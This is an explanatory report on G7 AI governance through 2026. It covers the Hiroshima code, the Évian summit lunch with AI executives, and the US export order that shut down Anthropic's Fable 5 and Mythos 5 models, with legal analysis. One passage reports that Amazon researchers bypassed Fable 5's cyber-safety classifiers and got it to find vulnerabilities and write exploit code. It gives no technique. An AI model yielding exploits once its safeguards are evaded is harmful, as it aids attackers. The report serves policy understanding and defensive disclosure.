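# Frontier AI developers and the G7: model standards, chip trade and defences against AI-enabled bioterrorism

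## What are the G7 and the frontier AI developers?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders hold an annual summit, in which the European Union (EU) also takes part. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The heads of these three companies joined G7 leaders for a working session on the last day of the June 2026 summit at Évian, France, as Bitter recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), Kirton counts only one earlier formal session between G7 leaders and private-sector guests at a summit, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

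### How the G7 works

The group began in 1975, when the French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed that six leaders meet at the château of Rambouillet, outside Paris, to talk about currencies, trade and energy after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the President of the European Commission first attended in 1977, according to *The G7* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. With Russia as a member, the group was the G8 from 1998 until 2014, when the other members suspended Russia for annexing Crimea.

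The G7 presidency changes every January in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over for 2027. The EU takes part in meetings but never holds the presidency. The presiding country sets the agenda, hosts the summit and the ministerial meetings, and can invite outsiders. Ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, do most of the drafting before the summit.

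The G7 has no treaty, permanent staff, offices or secretariat, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*. It cannot pass a law, fine a company or order a laboratory to open a model for inspection. Its promises take effect only when members act on them under their own laws. Members can still achieve a lot this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* cites their response to Russia's war in Ukraine, which included coordinated sanctions and a 2024 agreement to lend Kyiv an extra $50 billion, backed by profits from frozen Russian assets. In that case, the governments already had mostly the same goals.

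G7 meetings produce several kinds of document, which differ in who has agreed to them. All the leaders negotiate a leaders' statement, such as a communiqué or declaration, and accept it by consensus. Ministers agree on ministerial declarations, which often take up work that the leaders have set. In December 2025, the industry, digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2025) reported on a shared catalogue of AI tools for government, which their leaders had ordered that June. A chair's summary is the host's own account of a meeting. Under the definition in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025), the host may use it to express views that some participants never accepted. It can also contain agreed passages, as the G7 Research Group found in the 2025 summary from Kananaskis, Canada. None of these documents is legally binding.

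The G7 Research Group, a team at the University of Toronto, splits each summit's texts into separate commitments and grades the members on a sample of them. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) gives the group's counts for AI as follows.

| Summit | AI commitments | Compliance, and what the graded commitment was |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 75%: retraining workers |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 100%: sharing research results |
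| United States 2020 (online) | 0 | – |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 94%: backing the Global Partnership on AI |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 100%: telling ministers to start the Hiroshima Process |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | no grade |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 | no grade |

The Kananaskis figure covers the leaders' statement on AI. The chair's summary adds one more AI commitment, and another 22 commitments concern quantum technology, bringing the summit's total for the two subjects to 70. G7 Research Group's *G7 France* puts AI at just over 67% of those 70, which matches the Kananaskis figure. For 2024, the same publication puts AI at over 85% of 33 technology commitments, or at least 29, compared with 25 in the table, so the counts depend somewhat on who classifies the commitments.

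The average compliance score of 92% is higher than the 78% for G7 commitments of all kinds, and Kirton concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. For AI, this conclusion rests on four grades. One of the two perfect scores was for asking ministers to set up a working group, and none of the four commitments required a government to test a model, restrict a sale or impose a burden on a company. The record is therefore weak evidence of whether members would keep a harder promise.

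### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. Because the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft letters, its useful and dangerous skills come in one product.

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by Google, a Californian company. Meta and xAI are also American. Smaller developers elsewhere in the G7 include Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. China has its own developers, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model set off record losses in the shares of the American chip designer Nvidia in January 2025 (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Six of the seven G7 governments therefore depend largely on American-controlled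 companies for the strongest models their citizens and firms use. Bitter sees unease about this in the Évian guest list, which included the head of a leading AI company from every G7 country.

Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep a model closed, running it on their own servers and selling access, or they can publish its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. The difference matters for any agreement about access, because a developer can cut off a customer of a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight model from people who have copied it.

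Several governments have set up AI security institutes, called safety institutes in some countries, to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Kraus traces the first to a British taskforce of early 2023 with £100 million in funding. The United States launched its own institute that November, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for theirs. An international network followed in late 2024, with Australia, France and the EU also taking part. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The two oldest institutes thus survived the change in political mood, but CAISI is now expected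 to resist the kind of foreign rules that a common standard might lead to.

Governments can also regulate AI hardware through export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the transfer of a technology to certain countries, companies or persons. The United States uses them to keep advanced AI chips from China. Producing these chips depends on companies in several countries. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of them. The most advanced factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced kind, while Japanese companies make older types. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron in the United States as the third supplier. Because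 Taiwan and South Korea are outside the G7, and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU, a chip policy agreed among the seven members would still need the cooperation of all three.

### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders first made commitments on AI at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, and then largely left the subject alone until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. At Hiroshima in May 2023 they told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. Later that year it produced its main output, a voluntary code for companies called the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

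The code consists of eleven actions. Under the first, developers should test their systems throughout development and especially before release, with independent outsiders as well as their own staff. They should look at whether a system makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it helps people find and exploit flaws in software, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. Four of the other actions matter for what follows:

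- after release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse;
- they should publish a report on the capabilities, limits and test results of each significant new system;
- they should share information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers and with governments;
- they should protect model weights against theft, including theft by insiders.

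The rest cover topics such as risk policies, watermarks, technical standards, personal data and the use of AI for health and climate. Kraus reports that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has said the 2023 code drew heavily on voluntary commitments that leading companies had already made at the White House.

Testing for biological and cyber risks was therefore G7 policy well before Évian, but the code contains no test procedure, pass mark or penalty. Under the code, developers should not deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 did not define "substantial" and let each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. The governments offered the code as interim guidance while they worked out more lasting rules.

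They also asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, for a way to see whether companies followed it. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire built around the eleven actions, as described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A participating company must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the company under a "HAIP Brand", named after the initials of the process.

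OECD staff check that the company is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD may remove a company that has given inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but someone else would presumably have to discover the problem first.

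The first round brought 25 reports. At the end of November 2026 the OECD site listed 60, 35 of them from that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) also places Google in the first round. The site lists no report under the name of Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, but it does include a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Some of that breadth is deliberate, since the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version for small and medium-sized firms in May 2026 to extend the exercise beyond large model developers. Reporting may well help such firms win their customers' trust, but it is a weak check on a handful of frontier developers, because a developer can stay out and one that takes part describes itself.

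### The turn from risks to benefits

By then the G7's own emphasis had changed. At Kananaskis in June 2025 the leaders could not produce an overall communiqué, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to rifts between the United States and the other members. They did agree on several short statements, including the Statement on AI for Prosperity (G7, 2025), in which they promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help small firms adopt it, and deal with its demand for energy. The statement presents the Hiroshima Process mainly as a way to build trust among businesses and their customers. Kraus points out that the statement never uses the word "safety" and omits AI-enabled biological threats.

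Kirton counts 21 of the 24 commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, against 8 of the 47 at Kananaskis. That drop, from 88% to 17%, probably overstates the change. Reaching 21 requires counting some promises about lifelong learning, or about bringing women into AI development, as risk-related, and Kraus reads the Charlevoix text as mostly hopeful with some cautions. The contrast between the 2023 code and the 2025 statement is better evidence, because the code consists largely of instructions for managing risk and the statement hardly mentions it.

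A separate series of international AI summits, with many more countries, also shifted from safety to investment and adoption. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about safety, and the British hosts limited it to 100 people from 30 countries. Its declaration had 29 signatories, including China. The Seoul declaration in May 2024 had 11, and AI companies signed commitments on frontier safety there, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Paris summit in February 2025 drew more than 1,000 participants and was about investment and adoption. Its declaration was signed by 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked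 its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

The change of government in Washington explains only part of this, though Kraus treats the Trump administration as a main cause. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against regulation that would strangle AI, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 criticised vague codes of conduct. But France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, partly so that European companies could compete. Mistral was then a few months old, and one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, was warning that the cost of compliance could kill it.

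The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Every other G7 member did too, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations; later counts reach 91, presumably because some signed late. The text calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted. The United States had now endorsed two broad AI texts since refusing the one in Paris, and neither obliged it to do anything about frontier models.

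## What was proposed at the Évian summit in June 2026?

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a working lunch at Évian with executives from twelve AI and software companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum on testing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for an American-led standards body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly wanted democracies to cooperate on access to models, a chip trade that excludes China, and threats such as bioterrorism. The European governments mostly wanted assurance that they could keep using American models. The leaders included very little of this in the statement on growth they issued the same day. That statement contains their only frontier AI commitments known from the summit's texts.

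### The lunch of 17 June

The lunch started at 1:55 p.m. and ran for about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Besides the three frontier developers, Meta and the business software company Salesforce came from the United States. The other companies were Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan), Synthesia (United Kingdom) and Sarvam AI (India). The ministry's list did not include xAI or any company that mainly designs or makes chips.

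The leaders of the G7 and its guest countries all took part, Macron said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). The guests were Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. President Donald Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls. The summit included South Korea, whose cooperation any chip policy would need, but not Taiwan.

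Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and French President Emmanuel Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* described the seating as a sign that governments now treat the heads of AI companies as peers. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first executive to speak.

Five days earlier, the American government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, and Anthropic had shut both down worldwide. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told POLITICO that nobody at the lunch addressed this directly and that they instead discussed how far countries depend on one another's supply chains (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*). But Macron, when asked whether he had pressed Trump over the models, said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according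 to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Both accounts could be true if Macron spoke in general terms at the lunch or made his plea in another conversation.

### How the speeches became known

Reporters could not attend, so the evidence for what people said is uneven. OpenAI released excerpts of Altman's remarks, which The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) quotes at length. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, briefed reporters under his own name. Macron held a press conference, and Japan published a summary of its prime minister's remarks. Mensch, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia gave interviews.

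There is less to go on for Hassabis and Amodei. Axios quotes both of them directly, and its reporter claims to have confirmed the remarks without saying how. The fuller account of Amodei's requests comes from the American broadcaster CNBC, which relied on people who spoke on condition of anonymity. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays how many of them stood behind each claim:

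- Two people said that Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI.
- One of those two, and a third person, said that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead it.
- One person said that Amodei listed structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and cooperation on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

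Anthropic declined to comment, and neither Google DeepMind nor Carney's office immediately replied. The Indian Express printed the same list but took it from CNBC, so its story does not independently confirm it.

The only direct source for the requests on chips and bioterrorism is therefore one unnamed person. The chip request has some indirect support. POLITICO interviewed or obtained readouts from five people who were in the room, and one participant's detailed notes recorded several mentions of China. Riparbelli said afterwards that the G7 and its allies had to band together to keep autocratic countries from winning the AI race. A proposal to exclude China from the chip trade would have fit that conversation. The bioterrorism remark has no similar support, since Gomez, Mensch and Riparbelli discussed standards, supply chains, child safety and cyber threats in their published comments,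 but not biology.

### What each party asked for

Altman's forum would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide expert and impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. He argued that AI companies should not make these decisions themselves. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, adding that technologists know a lot about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity. He expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. He also said that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow American law while recognising the sovereignty of the other democracies present.

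Lehane then described a more commercial purpose for the forum. He told reporters that common standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", as quoted in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. He did not explain how. Presumably, if governments agreed on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs, the US government would have less reason to cut off foreign users at short notice.

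Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He said "everyone's been talking about" such a body. In the remarks Axios quotes, he did not say what it would test or whether developers would have to obey it.

Amodei's reported list covered much more than standards. It included structured access, which usually means that a developer lets selected users work with a model under set conditions instead of releasing it to everyone. Under the chip proposal, participating countries would trade chips and components with each other while keeping them from China. CNBC's source named cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence as topics but gave no details. Cooperation on bioterrorism could mean a shared list of dangerous experiments to test for, a common rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA, or an exchange of intelligence on terrorist groups, and these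 would involve different agencies and laws.

Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. This account is also second-hand, because Lehane relayed the comparison to reporters (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). It does fit Carney's public remarks. On the Sunday before the summit, he had likened reliance on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). He had also called for countries to share defences, adopt common standards and not release models with dangerous cyber capabilities "before others are ready" (CTV News, *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to*). That last point would constrain when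 a company can launch a product, and none of the three executives is reported to have offered anything like it.

Macron proposed what he called a platform for discussion and cooperation between "a number of democracies". Its members would set common standards and share what they learn about how frontier models affect cyber security, and security more broadly. He wanted to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might use them for attacks, but argued that democracies could not do this by refusing to cooperate with each other. On the order against Anthropic, he said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but that their reaction was "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down, Newsday reported.

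Other European leaders focused on access. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that it was in both Europe's and the United States' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely. Reuters reported that she cited aviation as a precedent for testing, saying, "We test planes before flying them." Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said the new technologies should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

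In practice, this request was for the trusted partners scheme, which would give selected countries or companies access to restricted American models. Most of what the press reported about it came from unnamed diplomats. One told Bloomberg that Macron planned to push for European access (*Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Macron himself said only that he expected progress on access in the coming weeks, Japan Today reported.

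Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, made a more general case for "trustworthy" AI. She recalled Japan's role in the Hiroshima Process, asked for attention to cyber security in finance, telecommunications and electricity, and mentioned plans to host an AI summit. According to the ministry's summary, she acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI. The summary does not record a position on who should set the standards.

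| Who | Main request | Who would lead | Who would take part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Access to models, a chip trade, and cooperation on cyber, bioterrorism and intelligence | United States | Democracies, with China outside the chip trade | Two unnamed people for the coalition, one for the list |
| Hassabis | Standards body | United States | Democracies | Quotations in Axios |
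| Altman | Forum for testing standards, analysis and cooperation | United States, according to Lehane | Democracies, according to Lehane | Excerpts released by OpenAI, and Lehane's briefing |
| Carney | Something like the Financial Stability Board | United States, according to two unnamed people | Not specified | Lehane's briefing |
| Macron | Platform for common standards and security cooperation | Shared | A number of democracies | Press conference |
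| Von der Leyen and Merz | Access to the best American models | Europe and the United States together | Access for all countries, in Merz's version | Public remarks |

### How the proposals differ

Everyone in the table could support common standards, which is probably why standards dominated the accounts afterwards. Riparbelli thought they would have the most impact and be the easiest to agree on. Gomez described the result more modestly to the Associated Press: "I think the consensus was we need something."

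The proposals differ on whether to build a closed club or an open forum. A testing standard generally becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, and China could apply the same tests without making them worse. A chip trade that excludes China needs a closed group, because it fails if members let chips reach outsiders. Members would also want to limit access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Amodei reportedly proposed a single coalition to cover all three. Other countries would have a reason to join, since they would receive models and chips as well as obligations, but a government that wants to take part in common testing may have to accept an anti-China trade policy.

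OpenAI was ambiguous about which countries would take part. Altman spoke of "globally accepted" standards and of cooperation among nations, which could include China. Lehane spoke of a space for "the different democratic countries". Carney's comparison, taken literally, would imply a broad membership, because China belongs to the G20. But he seems more likely to have meant how the board works than who sits on it.

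The American companies wanted Washington in charge, while Macron spoke of setting standards jointly. Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that leaders from other countries had acknowledged that the United States "certainly could play the lead role". The report that Carney agreed comes from unnamed people. Both accounts are secondhand, and neither shows a government publicly accepting American leadership. Mensch warned that a country which owns the standards can entrench its own companies abroad.

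Trump did not promise to lead anything in his reported comments. He called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI could be both great and bad and that America was ahead of China. The proposals for an American-led body thus depended on a government that had just acted alone against Anthropic and had not publicly said it wanted to lead one.

Von der Leyen, Merz and Macron wanted more people to have the strongest models, although a government worried about bioterrorism and cyber attacks might reasonably want fewer people to have them. Their argument was partly about security, since European banks and agencies could use the models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. It was also about trade, and Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment.

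American developers shared that commercial interest. Anthropic had just lost every user of its two newest models. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Axios interprets this as a call for democracies to stand together against authoritarian governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats it as a plea against conflicting national rules, which would break up the companies' market. The phrase supports either reading, and Anthropic had reason to want both unity among democracies and consistent rules.

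The Brookings commentary calls the executives' offer self-serving but recommends that governments accept it, provided civil society and governments help write the standards and someone enforces them. (Google and Meta donate to Brookings.) Judging by the quoted speeches, the criticism is fair. Altman told governments to make the rules, but neither he nor Hassabis is quoted saying what should happen to a company that fails or refuses a test.

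Gomez raised a different commercial concern at the lunch, saying that democracies should make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, because China currently holds second place. Cohere, Mistral and the governments that support them therefore want more from cooperation than access to American models. They also want to compete with those models, and a scheme that made American AI dependable for foreign customers might leave the two companies with fewer customers.

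### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders adopted nine statements at Évian, all unanimously. Going by their titles, none was about frontier AI. The subject appears in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a text mainly about trade imbalances, energy and supply chains. In it the leaders did the following:

- They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. The ministers should also consider productivity and jobs.
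- They asked the G7 cyber expert group, which works on cyber security in finance, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", in light of recent developments in frontier models.
- They encouraged further dialogue between cyber security agencies and the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

These instructions call for talks, and the paragraph sets no deadline for them. They partly cover cyber risk, one item on Amodei's reported list. The statement contains nothing on testing models before release, a standards body, an international forum, access to American models, biological risks, chips or China.

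The closest the leaders' statement comes to the chip proposal is a sentence on supply chains, where they promised to "deepen exchanges" on weaknesses in critical technologies and on the risk of technology leakage. A government could cite that sentence in support of tighter chip controls, but it does not oblige anyone to adopt them. In the same statement, the leaders welcomed an economic summit held on 11 June, which China had joined by video. They also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in a paragraph about energy and fertiliser, so the phrase is unlikely to refer to the order against Anthropic.

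Officials had probably settled the wording of the growth statement before Altman spoke. They had been negotiating the summit's texts for months, and the statement is dated the same day as the lunch, which ended at about 3:45 p.m. Its omissions are therefore not evidence that the leaders heard the executives' proposals and turned them down, though they do show that the governments had not agreed on chips, biology or model access beforehand, at least not in a form they were willing to put in this text.

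A second statement, the G7 leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors, says that research and policymaking benefit from "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The sentence limits their purpose to measuring the "impact on minors' safety". Bitter quotes the line about evaluations and standards as something that leaders unanimously agreed to, alongside the work of the cyber expert group, which makes it look like a commitment on frontier models. The leaders promised to support research on minors' safety, but did not promise to test models for their ability to help with cyber attacks or biological weapons.

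Macron's announcement at his press conference was more ambitious than either text. He said of the platform of democracies, "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", and described a broad consensus that international cooperation was necessary. Gomez and Lehane also described a consensus, but only on looking for a way to align standards. The announcement came without a membership list, budget or test procedure. Macron left those to ministers, who were to finish the work at a meeting in September.

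## Who may use the most powerful American models?

Foreigners can use most American AI models, but since June 2026 the US government has had considerable influence over who gets the strongest ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Diplomats at Évian discussed a trusted partners scheme that would give allies more dependable access, but by mid-October no government appears to have announced one. The EU and the United Kingdom were instead getting access case by case, to some models and not others.

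### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyber attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws.

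A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government before releasing them. Anthropic says that American and British government testers helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon still found a way round them. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

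At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older ones running.

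Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic said he gave no specifics. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who then blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this report rests on one source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

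The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business reported that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic said it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep this capability from anyone. Officials could still have worried about a worse bypass. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it expected someone to eventually find one that unlocked a wide range of attacks.

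Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The annex covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters figure in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, as Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more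 than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 did not. When the export control ended after 18 days, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad, but it restored access only for the American organisations approved on 26 June. It said it was still coordinating with the government about its international partners. In the second half of July, only approved US institutions could use Mythos, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign partners had no published rule to consult while they waited on the talks between Anthropic and the US government.

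OpenAI accepted similar limits without receiving an order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI described this as a short-term step. In July, CNBC reported that the White House might get a decisive say over who receives early access to the most advanced models. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* quoted an official's denial that the government approves or rejects releases; the official said all cooperation was voluntary. That may be legally correct, but developers have a strong reason to cooperate after seeing Anthropic lose its two newest models overnight.

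### How an export control can reach a hosted model

If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the next office, American export law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, including employees on temporary work visas.

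The Commerce Department usually publishes rules on which items need a licence. It can also privately tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a certain transaction now needs one. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It also sent one to Anthropic, but that letter applied to every foreign national.

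Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under its own regulations, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported cyber abilities provide some factual basis for using the second power, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

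It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user never sees them. To restrict foreign users inside the United States, the department needs this exchange to count as a "release" of the model's technology. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* collect several reasons to think that it does not:

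- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
- When it revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release.
- Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code.
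- A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think it lacks that power now.

The department's best counterargument is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. A user who can copy much of what a model does has arguably received some of its technology. But if, under the rule on object code, the chance of laboriously recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every chat with a model one. The government has a stronger case for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly, because the weights and the model's architecture together are the whole working model.

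The courts may never settle this question, because the department withdrew the order a week after Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives had already asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 act requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

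### Why Anthropic closed the models to everyone

Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows only a user's approximate location, so blocking foreign addresses would not have stopped foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the order also covered.

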